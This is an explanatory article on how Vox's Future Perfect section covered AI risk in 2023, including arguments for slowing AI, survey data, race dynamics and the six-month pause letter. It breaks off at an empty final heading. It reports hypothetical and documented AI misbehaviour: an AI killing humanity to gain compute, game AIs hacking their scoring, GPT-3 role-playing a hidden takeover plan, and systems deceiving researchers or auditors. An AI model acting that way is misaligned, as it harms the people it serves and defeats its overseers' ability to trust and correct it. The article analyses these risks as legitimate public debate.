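# Vox Future Perfect and AI risk in 2023: the case for slowing down

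## Future Perfect and what it said about AI before March 2023

Vox is an American news website that specializes in explanatory articles. Its Future Perfect section opened on 15 October 2018 and covers subjects such as global poverty, factory farming, pandemics and artificial intelligence. In 2023, in the months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the section's writers argued that companies should develop AI more slowly and covered the year's main public disputes over how dangerous the technology might become.

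In March 2023, Sigal Samuel published the fullest case for slowing down AI. She is a senior reporter who writes about AI, neuroscience and their ethical implications, and she was religion editor of The Atlantic before joining Vox, according to Interfaith America's short profile *Sigal Samuel*. Kelsey Piper had covered AI for the section since its first months. She founded the student group Stanford Effective Altruism, then led a writing team at the recruiting company Triplebyte, and joined Vox in September 2018, according to EA Forum's *Kelsey Piper*.

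### What "effective altruism-inspired" means

Vox's author page *Kelsey Piper* describes Future Perfect as its "effective-altruism-inspired section on the world's biggest challenges". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and many of its members give priority to risks from AI. According to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile account, that priority became official in 2016. That year, Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, made AI safety a priority area, and 80,000 Hours, the movement's leading career-advice organization, named AI the world's most pressing problem.

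Vox's Future Perfect is defined primarily by how it chooses subjects. Dylan Matthews, who led the section with the editor Elbert Ventura, said at the launch that some topics with large effects on people got little coverage in ordinary news sections, in an interview published in Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). In the talk *Future Perfect — a year of coverage*, Piper compared the section to a sports desk, whose journalists assume that their readers care about sport. Future Perfect's writers likewise assume that their readers care about the world's most important questions.

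Piper said in the same talk that she, Matthews and Vox's co-founder Ezra Klein were all effective altruists, and that she found many of her stories by reading the movement's online forum. But she insisted that Future Perfect was "not an EA project". The section sent readers to GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, but she said Future Perfect would cover GiveWell in detail if it turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts.

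In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how journalists cover technology, argues that reporters pass on warnings of an AI catastrophe without saying that effective altruists and the overlapping "rationalist" movement shaped them, or who funds the work behind them. She is criticizing the press in general, and she quotes Piper's candid account of how far the two movements overlap. But the complaint fits at least one of Piper's own pieces. Her long explainer of November 2022 quoted two Open Philanthropy analysts, Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, on how AI could escape human control, and did not mention the foundation's place in effective altruism. The movement supplied a good part of the explainer's argument, but Piper also quoted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, and Yann LeCun of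 Meta, who thinks the fear is baseless.

The section's funding raises a similar question. The Rockefeller Foundation, which has no particular connection to effective altruism, gave $380,000 over 14 months to start Future Perfect. Piper said that the section would probably refuse money from Open Philanthropy or the Centre for Effective Altruism, since readers might then doubt that its writers could speak freely. Some later donors had a closer interest in AI. EA Forum's *Future Perfect* lists James McClave, a financier, as a major donor in 2020 and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. McClave and his wife, Emily Berger, run that foundation, and it gave the section about $2.5 million, as Tolan reported for CNN in *One of the top donors to a pro-Biden dark-money group* (2024). McClave was also an early investor in Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. It is hard to say what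 kind of AI coverage would serve that interest. An investor in Anthropic stands to lose if the whole industry slows down, but might gain if the public comes to prefer a company with a reputation for caution.

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of effective altruism's largest backers, was the donor who caused the most embarrassment. He too had invested in Anthropic, leading a $580 million funding round, according to Fortune (2022). In August 2022 his family foundation awarded Future Perfect $200,000 for a reporting project on what Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant* describes as technological and innovation bottlenecks to human progress. FTX collapsed that November, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Matthews disclosed the grant in an article about the collapse and wrote that Future Perfect owned its content and kept its editorial independence.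 A Vox spokesperson then told the website Defector that the section had spent $14,000, had put the project on hold, and would give the rest to a restitution fund if one were created. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* harshly criticizes Matthews's article as an arrogant defense of effective altruism, but it rejects the idea that the money bought coverage and objects instead to newsrooms depending on billionaires at all.

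Vox's standing reply, on Piper's author page, is that editors make their decisions separately from fundraising. Piper's talk offers a more interesting one, that without the grants the section would probably have published more about AI. Articles on AI did fairly well, while articles on global health drew few readers, and the grants meant the section's writers had less pressure to chase page views than other departments at Vox. If she is right, philanthropy mostly paid for the articles on malaria and cash transfers. She was speaking as an insider in the section's first year, before any of the donors with money in Anthropic appeared.

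### The alignment problem

Both writers built their case on the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers want and not just what they literally specify. Samuel explained it in *The case for slowing down AI* (March 2023) with a thought experiment in which engineers ask an extremely capable system to calculate the number of atoms in the universe. The system can do the job better with more computing power, and best with every computer on Earth, so it releases an engineered virus that kills everyone and leaves the infrastructure intact. It then produces the rigorous count the engineers asked for, by a means they would have ruled out if they had thought to mention it.

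The system in the story need not be malicious. Russell has described the general problem in mathematical terms, which Piper quoted in her November 2022 explainer. If a system optimizes a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. The objective doesn't penalize those values, and they may slightly improve something it does measure. In Samuel's example, the objective includes the accuracy of the count but not the number of people alive.

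Samuel granted that the example sounds far-fetched, but she pointed to more than 60 smaller cases in which researchers had documented an AI system doing something other than what its designer wanted. In one kind of case, a program meant to learn a video game gets the high score by hacking the scoring system instead of learning to play. She saw the same problem in an Amazon hiring algorithm, which looked for applicants who resembled those Amazon had typically preferred, picked up on words in résumés associated with women, and rejected women. Amazon presumably wanted the best applicants, but its engineers had not specified that.

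These cases show that real systems can follow their instructions without doing what people intended. For such a fault to cause human extinction, AI systems would have to become far more capable than a résumé filter, and people would have to fail to notice or correct the fault in time. Piper had defended both claims in much of her earlier writing on AI.

### Piper's explainers, 2018 to 2022

Her first long article on the subject, "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity", appeared in December 2018, two months after the section opened. It covered the basics of AI and the arguments that it could endanger humanity, and quoted Russell and the AI safety researcher Rosie Campbell, among others, according to CHAI (2018), Russell's research center at Berkeley.

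A year into the job, Piper was openly unsure whether such articles helped. In her talk she contrasted two stories readers might take away. In the simple story, technology companies will probably do something stupid, and governments should regulate them before they do. In the more complicated one, anyone who builds advanced AI, whether a company, a government or a nonprofit, will face technical problems so hard that even conservative-looking regulation may not prevent a bad result. She worried that journalists might persuade many people of the simple story, use up public goodwill on it, and then find that the complicated one was true.

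In August 2022 she wrote about the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers in "There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers". Ethics researchers study existing harms, such as privacy violations or a lending system that refuses women the credit limits it would grant to equally qualified men. Alignment researchers worry that human oversight will stop working as systems grow more powerful, until people have handed the future to systems whose goals they neither understand nor control. Fortune described a bitter, entrenched schism that had become caught up in racial and gender politics because most prominent safety researchers were white men and the ethics community was more diverse. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, said in a talk that November that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) retells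 the remark in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*.

Piper thought the fight was unnecessary. She saw alignment as in some ways the problem of AI bias on a much larger scale, since in both cases people give decision-making power to systems they don't fully understand and can't always audit. She noted that climate researchers who study today's heat waves don't tend to condemn colleagues who model the worst case for the end of the century. The comparison is imperfect because climate researchers agree on the mechanism, and cutting emissions helps with both present and future harm. Many AI ethics researchers doubt that the future catastrophe is real, and they see talk of it as competition for attention and money. Fixing a biased lending model also does little to help people control a system capable enough to resist changes.

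"AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating", from November 2022, is her fullest statement of the danger before ChatGPT. She wrote that for a decade, engineers had improved neural networks (programs loosely modeled on the brain) mostly by making them bigger and training them on more data, and that nobody had yet found the point where this stopped working. She added that a small change to a system would often improve its performance a good deal without the engineers understanding why.

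She then argued that good behavior in training is weak evidence of good goals. She adopted Cotra's point that training rewards a system for looking good to the researchers who judge it, and that a system can score well while disregarding what they want. Piper asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to play an AI bent on taking over humanity and to put its "real thoughts" in brackets. When offered a job helping children learn to read, the model produced a polite acceptance and, in brackets, a plan to collect data on the pupils and find ways to control people. Piper acknowledged that GPT-3 was playing a part on her instructions and was not plotting anything, but the exercise did show that even a fairly simple model can produce reassuring words alongside quite different reasoning.

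She also cited a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI's effects would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Her claim that nearly half of the smartest people working on AI believed this went further than the survey supports. The figure covers only the researchers who chose to answer, and the median respondent thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one.

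Near the end of the article, Piper wrote that the most helpful regulation might be to slow the development of extremely powerful systems. She expected the big technology companies to hate the idea and moved on. Samuel took up the proposal four months later.

### The race argument

By February 2023 Piper had turned from what AI systems might do to what their makers might do under pressure. On 7 February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented a version of the Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot and announced that "the race starts today". Piper replied that month with *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?*, a short argument about incentives.

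Piper wrote that most researchers are not reckless, and that if they noticed signs of deception or advanced planning in a system they were building, they would be alarmed and stop. Even those who doubted that alignment was a serious concern would want to fix the fault before they built anything larger. But managers at competing companies think first about whether a rival will deploy before they do, because technology markets often go to a single winner (Google had nearly 93 percent of search). As Piper put it, "Slowing down for safety checks risks that someone else will get there first." Each company therefore has a reason to cut its checks, even if all its staff would prefer to be careful. Governments can face the same pressure. If American officials expect China to build a powerful AI weapon first, they may push unready systems into use. Piper concluded that even if alignment turned out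 to be very solvable, doing complex technical work in a rush to beat a competitor was a recipe for failure.

The checks matter because methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones. Piper compared this to raising a child. If you can always tell when your three-year-old is lying, you can keep him from misbehaving by asking him whether he has misbehaved. If you still rely on that plan when he is a teenager, he will get away with a great deal.

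The comparison also casts doubt on her first premise, that researchers will stop if they see warning signs, because a system that can deceive them may show none. In that case, even a single laboratory with no rivals and unlimited time could still go wrong. Piper partly acknowledged this when she made her optimism conditional on "good enough visibility" into the problem. On her account, racing makes things worse because it takes away time researchers might use to gain that visibility. Her argument therefore supports slowing down only if researchers would use the extra time to learn how to look inside these systems.

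Piper found one company that had planned for the danger. OpenAI's charter, its public statement of principles, contains a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a human can do. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the clause reads, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. This directly addresses the race problem, since a company that joins the leader no longer has a reason to cut corners to beat it. But the clause covers only the final period before AGI, so it did not limit the competition over chatbots and search in early 2023. It also names no outside judge of whether a rival is safety-conscious enough to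 deserve help.

OpenAI had set off that contest by releasing ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within weeks, teachers were worrying about essays and journalists about their jobs. Google and Baidu, the Chinese search company, hurried to launch competing chatbots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Google's decision to "recalibrate" its concern for safety disappointing. The new Bing reached test users in February, and a New York Times reporter published a disturbing conversation in which the chatbot, also known as Sydney, seemed to be trying to break up his marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer later described that article as one of the most-read in the newspaper's history, Weiss-Blatt notes. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, which could respond to images as well as text. By then, many people were asking how fast AI companies ought to move, which had been a question for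 specialists when Piper raised it in November. Samuel published her answer in March.

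## Sigal Samuel's argument for slowing down and the three objections she answers

Samuel's article came out on 20 March 2023 in a Future Perfect package called "Against doomerism". Vox's *Against doomerism* (2023) cited an international poll in which most young people agreed that "humanity is doomed", and answered that people have good reason to expect a better future if they work for it. Other contributors wrote about climate optimism and the efficiency of Dutch farming. Samuel wrote about how AI might kill everyone, but she presented slowing down as a hopeful choice. People cannot uninvent the nuclear bomb or the tools for engineering pathogens, but they had not yet built catastrophic AI and could still decide not to.

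Samuel's argument has four premises:

1. AI systems may come to match or surpass people in many domains, and nobody has solved the alignment problem for such systems.
2. A system of that kind could destroy humanity. Samuel called this speculative but "not out of the question", and cited a survey of machine learning researchers.
3. The same fault already does harm on a smaller scale, for example in biased hiring software, so people who care only about present harms also have a reason to slow down.
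4. Societies can slow a technology down, and the usual reasons for not trying it with AI are weak.

She concluded that developers should slow down until they have more technical know-how and governments have better rules.

Samuel said little about the benefits that waiting would delay. She mentioned that AI might speed up drug discovery and climate modeling, and replied only that many experts think the risks are too large. A reader who expects AI to cure major diseases could accept all four premises and still think that a long delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. The third premise also supports a rather different policy from the second, since a company can audit a résumé filter before using it without anyone having to stop training larger models.

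Samuel spoke to Grace, the lead researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, to Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and to Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies China. She also quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University (who sat on OpenAI's board, though the article gives only her university post), Rosie Campbell of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and a paper from Anthropic. Her sources for the opposing view were unnamed Silicon Valley technologists, an unnamed Microsoft executive and ChatGPT. She quoted nobody who doubts that AI could cause human extinction, although Piper had quoted one, Yann LeCun, four months earlier. The three objections Samuel answers are all compatible with the danger being real. Her case to a reader who thinks it imaginary consists of the atom-counting thought experiment, some small documented failures and the survey.

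### What the researchers said

AI Impacts ran that survey in the summer of 2022. It emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17 percent) replied, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). For the question Samuel relied on, respondents had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

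Samuel used the same headline figure as Piper, the 48 percent of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance. She didn't mention that the median answer was 5 percent or that a quarter of respondents answered zero. On average, respondents gave the extremely good outcome a 24 percent chance and the extremely bad one 14 percent. She also didn't mention that the question assumed such machines would exist. For anyone who thinks they may never exist, a 10 percent chance of disaster if they do is a smaller chance overall.

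Grace's team repeated the survey in late 2023 with authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 people took part, or 15 percent of those contacted. Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that the share giving at least a 10 percent chance to the worst outcome fell to 38 percent, and the average estimate fell from 14 to 9 percent. Only 559 people had answered that question in 2022, against 2,704 in 2023, so the 2023 figures are probably the better estimates. But when the team asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, between 41 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording. Wording made a far larger difference in a related study that the team cites, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how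 researchers asked.

Some AI researchers object to the AI Impacts surveys themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, says he read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because too many of them started from the existential-risk point of view. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions named no mechanism for extinction. Open Philanthropy had partly funded AI Impacts, according to the article. Samuel's survey evidence and two of her main interviewees therefore came from closely connected organizations, and she didn't tell readers about the connections.

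Grace has a good answer to the suspicion that only worried people took the survey. She writes in her *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5 percent. But that doesn't address van Erven's complaint, because it is hard to treat an estimate as expert evidence when it comes from someone who has barely thought about the question.

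For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in mid-2024 what one thing about AI worried them most, rather than asking for probabilities. They analyzed 4,260 responses to the wider survey. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use. The two surveys' results are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Participation is a problem for this survey too, because the final sample was about 4 percent of the people invited.

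The 2023 survey question most useful for Samuel's argument drew much less attention. Grace's team asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster. Just under 5 percent chose "much slower", the option closest to what Cotra wanted. The question told respondents to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of losing a race can't easily explain the result. In 2023, then, many researchers thought AI might be catastrophic and did not want it to slow down. Opinion may have moved a long way since. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

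### Whether anyone can slow a technology down

Technologists often told Samuel that if they didn't build something, someone else would. She replied with examples of technologies that people have restricted or chosen not to pursue, which she took from Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). If the objection is that nobody can ever slow a technology, one example is enough to refute it. Whether the examples show that people can slow AI depends on how similar those technologies are to AI.

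From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that by Grace's figure kills 500,000 people a year. It could do so because no company can sell a vaccine in the United States without its approval. No agency had comparable power over AI training in 2023. Regulators were also reacting to harm that had already occurred, since children in a 1960s trial had developed rheumatic fever. Grace uses the ban to show that societies often slow technologies out of "even probably-excessive caution". The case is awkward for Samuel because it is evidence that restraint is possible but also that it can lead to deaths.

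Recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, is closer to what Samuel had in mind. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments because of a danger nobody had yet observed. They met at Asilomar in California the next year, and federal research guidelines followed in 1976. But the halt was short and ended in rules, which the government could easily enforce because many of the scientists depended on public grants. By contrast, private companies dominate AI, as Samuel herself stressed.

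Human cloning is Grace's best example of restraint across borders. Hardly anyone pursues it in any country, she writes, and governments managed this without an explicit agreement. She adds that a scientist in China went to prison after editing the genes of babies. But the benefits of cloning would take a generation to arrive, whereas a company can sell a new AI model within weeks. Samuel didn't use nuclear power or fracking, which are also on Grace's list and would have been better tests because large industries stood to make money from them fairly soon.

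She conceded that the incentives to build AI were strong enough to feel like gravity, and she suggested several ways to weaken them:

- Governments could give academics free or cheap computing, so that researchers without a profit motive would act as a counterweight to companies.
- The public could stigmatize work that is unhelpfully fast, so that companies lose reputation by doing it.
- Industry and academia could agree on voluntary standards, which legislators could later make binding.
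- Journals could verify a result and announce it without printing details that would help other laboratories go faster.

The computing proposal might well speed AI up, since it would bring more researchers and hardware into the field. Grace's list includes the opposite measure, reducing the computing available for AI. The publishing proposal has a precedent in Leo Szilard, the physicist who persuaded some of his colleagues in the late 1930s to keep their work on nuclear fission secret from Germany. As Samuel tells it, he was partly successful until he came to fear a German bomb, the same fear that lies behind the second objection she answers. He then wrote to President Roosevelt with Albert Einstein to urge an American program, which became the Manhattan Project.

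### The race with China

At a Microsoft event in February 2023, Samuel asked whether the United States should slow AI progress. An executive replied that he didn't believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had decided to. Samuel gave three people's answers to this objection.

Toner argued against thinking of AI as a race. She said it is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so how countries use and regulate it matters more than who "gets" it first. This is persuasive about most uses of AI, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of Samuel's article. If one system could become powerful enough to kill everyone, it might also give its owner an enormous advantage, and it would matter a great deal who built it first.

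Ding thought China might move more slowly than the United States, because its government wants technology it can control and an unpredictable chatbot could say almost anything about politics. China did regulate generative AI, as he expected, with interim rules that took effect in August 2023 and required security assessments for many public chatbots. But the rules restricted what chatbots could say more than how capable companies could make them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model at the time.

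In her essay, Grace answers by treating a race as a game between two sides that can each build or hold off. Building lowers a side's payoff by one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. In what she calls a suicide race, any building destroys everything, and each side loses ten. She then mixes the two, so that building leads to destruction half the time and to an ordinary arms race otherwise. The table gives one side's expected payoffs.

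| Game | Both hold off | You build alone | Rival builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Half chance of destruction | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, you should build no matter what the rival does, and in the suicide race you should never build. If the chance of destruction is 50 percent, you should build if the rival builds and hold off if they hold off. Grace argues that people who say "arms race" assume they are in the first game without checking.

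Grace's numbers can also support the executive. On these payoffs, building alone is worthwhile whenever the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and the median researcher put it at about 5 percent. Grace says she made the payoffs up, and extinction is surely far worse than losing a race. If destruction means a loss of 200 units instead of ten, building alone is no longer worthwhile at a 5 percent risk. But the larger loss makes no difference once the rival is building, because the danger then exists whatever you do, and building remains the better choice until the risk passes 90 percent. So the game supports holding off only if the other side will hold off too. Grace later described the temptation to build in Time, where she imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, and one person reasoning that Bob might sprint for them and that he could sprint more carefully than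 Bob.

For the case where China really is racing, Samuel also quoted Grace's claim that one side's safety work can bring its rival "halfway to full safety", and that this gain outweighs the smaller chance of coming first. Grace's essay bases this on one worked example in a spreadsheet. The example assumes that an unaligned system has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, that the rival spends nothing on safety, and that the rival benefits from half of the other side's safety work, which is where "halfway" comes from. If a rival ignored the research or couldn't apply it, the advantage would shrink or vanish. Grace presents the example as a reason to doubt the intuition in favor of racing, and says that the answer is "sensitive to a lot of different parameters".

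She also argued that if fear of China were the only thing stopping the United States from slowing down, China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect agreement. But when American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, a Treasury official replied, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). China dismissed the appeal as a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Samuel had pointed to nuclear nonproliferation as proof that rivals can cooperate, but an expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

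None of this shows that an agreement is impossible, and Samuel claimed only that one was worth attempting. For readers who had given up on diplomacy, she mentioned that the United States could force China to slow down by restricting exports of advanced chips, though she admitted that this might make diplomacy harder.

### Learning safety from advanced AI

The third objection comes from people who build AI and say they care about safety. They argue that researchers need to get closer to advanced AI before they can make it safe, just as people who had only seen horses and carts could not have written good safety rules for cars. Campbell had replied in 2018 that people in the age of carts might still have thought of safety belts, turn signals and an agreement on which side of the road to drive on. Cotra told Samuel that she would have been more sympathetic to the objection ten years earlier,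 before language models could do so many strange and general things. Grace said there were already "heaps of research" to do on what happens inside language models.

This is a strong reply to anyone who says that safety researchers in 2023 had nothing to study. But Samuel left out a more careful version of the objection, which appears in Grace's own essay. If developers can delay only for a limited time, perhaps because they have a small lead over a competitor, and safety research is more productive when the systems are more advanced, then they should save the delay for later. Grace thought this and several other arguments for moving fast in the short run were plausible, and wrote that "they could basically all go either way". Her conclusion was also more tentative than Samuel's. She saw a case for and against near-term efforts to slow AI, guessed that they were a good idea, and mainly wanted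 people to think about them.

Some recent research does depend on stronger models. In "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures" (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. No model available in March 2023 could have done that, so a halt then would have ruled the experiment out. But the agents were repairing small open models much weaker than themselves, which fits Grace's remark that researchers could still learn plenty from simpler systems. The experiment also dealt only with failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Samuel's argument is mostly about what would be a harder case, a system that hides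 its goals well.

### Cotra's three scenarios and the problem with a long pause

Cotra told Samuel that people ask too often when transformative AI will arrive and too seldom how suddenly. Transformative AI means AI able to automate the human work that drives science, technology and the economy. She compared three ways the next 20 years might go:

1. Progress shoots upward over the next two years.
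2. Everyone stops all work on AI capabilities for 18 years, then resumes, and progress shoots upward over the following two.
3. Progress continues gradually for the full 20 years.

She preferred gradual progress, and likened it to "flattening the curve" in the Covid-19 pandemic, when quarantine spread infections out so that hospitals could cope. The long pause and the gradual path reach transformative AI on the same date, but after a long pause society has to adjust to everything in two years.

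The jump comes from a hardware overhang. Chips keep improving while AI training has stopped, so developers who resume can use far more computing power than before. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, then after a halt of *t* years the same budget buys 2^(*t*/2.5) times as much. That is about 147 times as much after 18 years, but only about 15 percent more after six months, which is hardly an overhang. The 18-year figure depends heavily on the doubling time. It would be 512 times if computing doubled every two years, and 64 times if it doubled every three. A halt might also slow the chips themselves, since chipmakers would lose some of their most eager customers.

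Cotra's own ideal was to stop making AI more powerful for five to ten years, while society got used to existing systems and researchers did as much safety work as they usefully could. Developers would then make AI slightly more powerful, wait another five to ten years, and repeat. On the same assumption, a fixed budget buys four times as much computing after a five-year halt and 16 times as much after ten. Both figures are much less than 147, but still a lot more than "slightly". If developers used all the extra computing each time, her plan would produce a series of sudden jumps.

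Her ideal plan avoids her own objection only if developers leave most of the new computing power unused. Each halt would have to end with a new limit set slightly above the last one, whereas the 18-year pause in her second scenario ends with no limit. But the unused computing power would still be available. After two ten-year halts, a dollar would buy 256 times as much of it as at the start, and anyone who broke the limit could make the whole jump at once. A single company or government would therefore gain more by leaving the plan the longer it had worked.

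## The six-month pause letter and the extinction statement

Samuel and Cotra wanted a slowdown, a lasting reduction in how fast AI systems become more capable. Within about ten weeks of Samuel's article, two nonprofits published documents that took different positions. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which tries to steer powerful technologies away from catastrophe, asked for a pause, a temporary halt to one kind of training. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserves priority, but did not ask for a halt. People can hold one of these three positions without the others. Piper wanted a slowdown but doubted that the pause would help, and Sam Altman signed the May statement after criticizing the March letter.

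### The request for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any "training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The pause should be public and verifiable, and should include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". In the meantime, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, liability rules and ways to track large pools of computing power. Other AI research could continue, and companies could keep selling their existing products.

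FLI gave no number for the threshold. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it suggested measuring a model's power by the total computation used to train it. OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so other companies would have had to guess where the limit lay. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter also did not explain how anyone would verify a pause.

It was just as unclear when the pause would end. Six months was the minimum, and nobody in 2023 knew how to show that a more capable system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Signatories could therefore have been asking for a short delay or a halt of perhaps many years, depending on whether they took the six-month figure or the safety standard seriously. FLI admitted that its governance proposals would take longer than six months, and said a pause could help channel the political will for them.

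FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The early signatories included Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* that at least four Google employees signed, three of them from DeepMind, but nobody from OpenAI. Altman's name briefly appeared on the list. Someone had shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and people maliciously added false names. FLI then tightened its checks, and its page now shows 31,810 signatures.

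### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories what they had meant by signing the letter. They emailed 143, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

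Most of these signatories signed to get somebody's attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he didn't think a thousand signatures would make a difference by themselves. Others mostly wanted the public to notice. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about, and they talked more about job losses, misinformation, fraud and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was an exception, arguing that even a 1 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it.

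About a quarter of the people contacted replied, and all of them were early signatories, so the study can't establish what the typical signer believed. But it suggests that the signature count is a poor measure of support for a pause and an even poorer measure of belief in extinction.

### Piper's doubts about six months

In *Is it time for a pause?*, published in April on the blog Planned Obsolescence rather than in Vox, Piper (2023) wrote that if it were up to her, she would slow AI development down immediately "and then later slow down even more". She was much more optimistic about humanity's chances with 20 years to prepare than with five. She also thought it was a golden age for alignment research, because models had finally become capable enough for useful experiments on deception and control. But she was unsure whether FLI's proposal would help or hurt.

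One of Piper's worries was that the pause might affect only OpenAI, since most labs could not have trained anything larger than GPT-4 within six months anyway. While OpenAI waited, its rivals could rush to train models of GPT-4's size. OpenAI would then feel more pressure to get ahead again, and might start an even larger training run than it had planned. FLI had answered a similar worry about other countries by saying that six months was too short for them to catch up. But Piper's argument would hold even if no one caught up, as long as OpenAI saw its lead shrinking.

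Matthew Barnett, whose Twitter thread readers discussed beneath Piper's post, went further. He thought OpenAI should keep its lead for when its systems became dangerous, a version of the argument for saving a delay until later that Grace had found plausible. His plan depends on trusting the leading company to stop then, which is roughly what Piper had doubted in February when she wrote about the race.

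Piper also asked what the labs would do during the pause. She thought it could change everything if they used it to agree on binding standards and good tests for dangerous models. If they just waited and then resumed, people might conclude that the pause had been for show. She could not tell whether such a small step would lead to larger ones or mislead people about how much it would take to solve the problem.

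She preferred audits, in which each lab would commit to having a third party test every new generation of model for dangerous capabilities, and governments would require oversight before dangerous models were trained. Audits slow development only if failing one has consequences. If failure stops the training, Piper's policy is also a pause, but one that begins when there is evidence of danger and applies to any company that reaches that point. That seems better designed than a halt with a fixed date. Its weakness is that the most dangerous system might be able to deceive its auditors, a problem Piper herself had described with her comparison to a lying teenager.

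Piper thought the most important pause would come later, when the next model might be powerful enough to make humans obsolete. She thought developers should then stop for as long as alignment research needed. She valued a pause in 2023 mainly as a step toward recognizing that moment and being able to act on it. In a footnote, she mentioned that Musk was reportedly working on a competitor to OpenAI, which raised the suspicion that he wanted time to catch up, though she did not think this was the full explanation. Musk announced the company, xAI, that July.

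### The extinction statement

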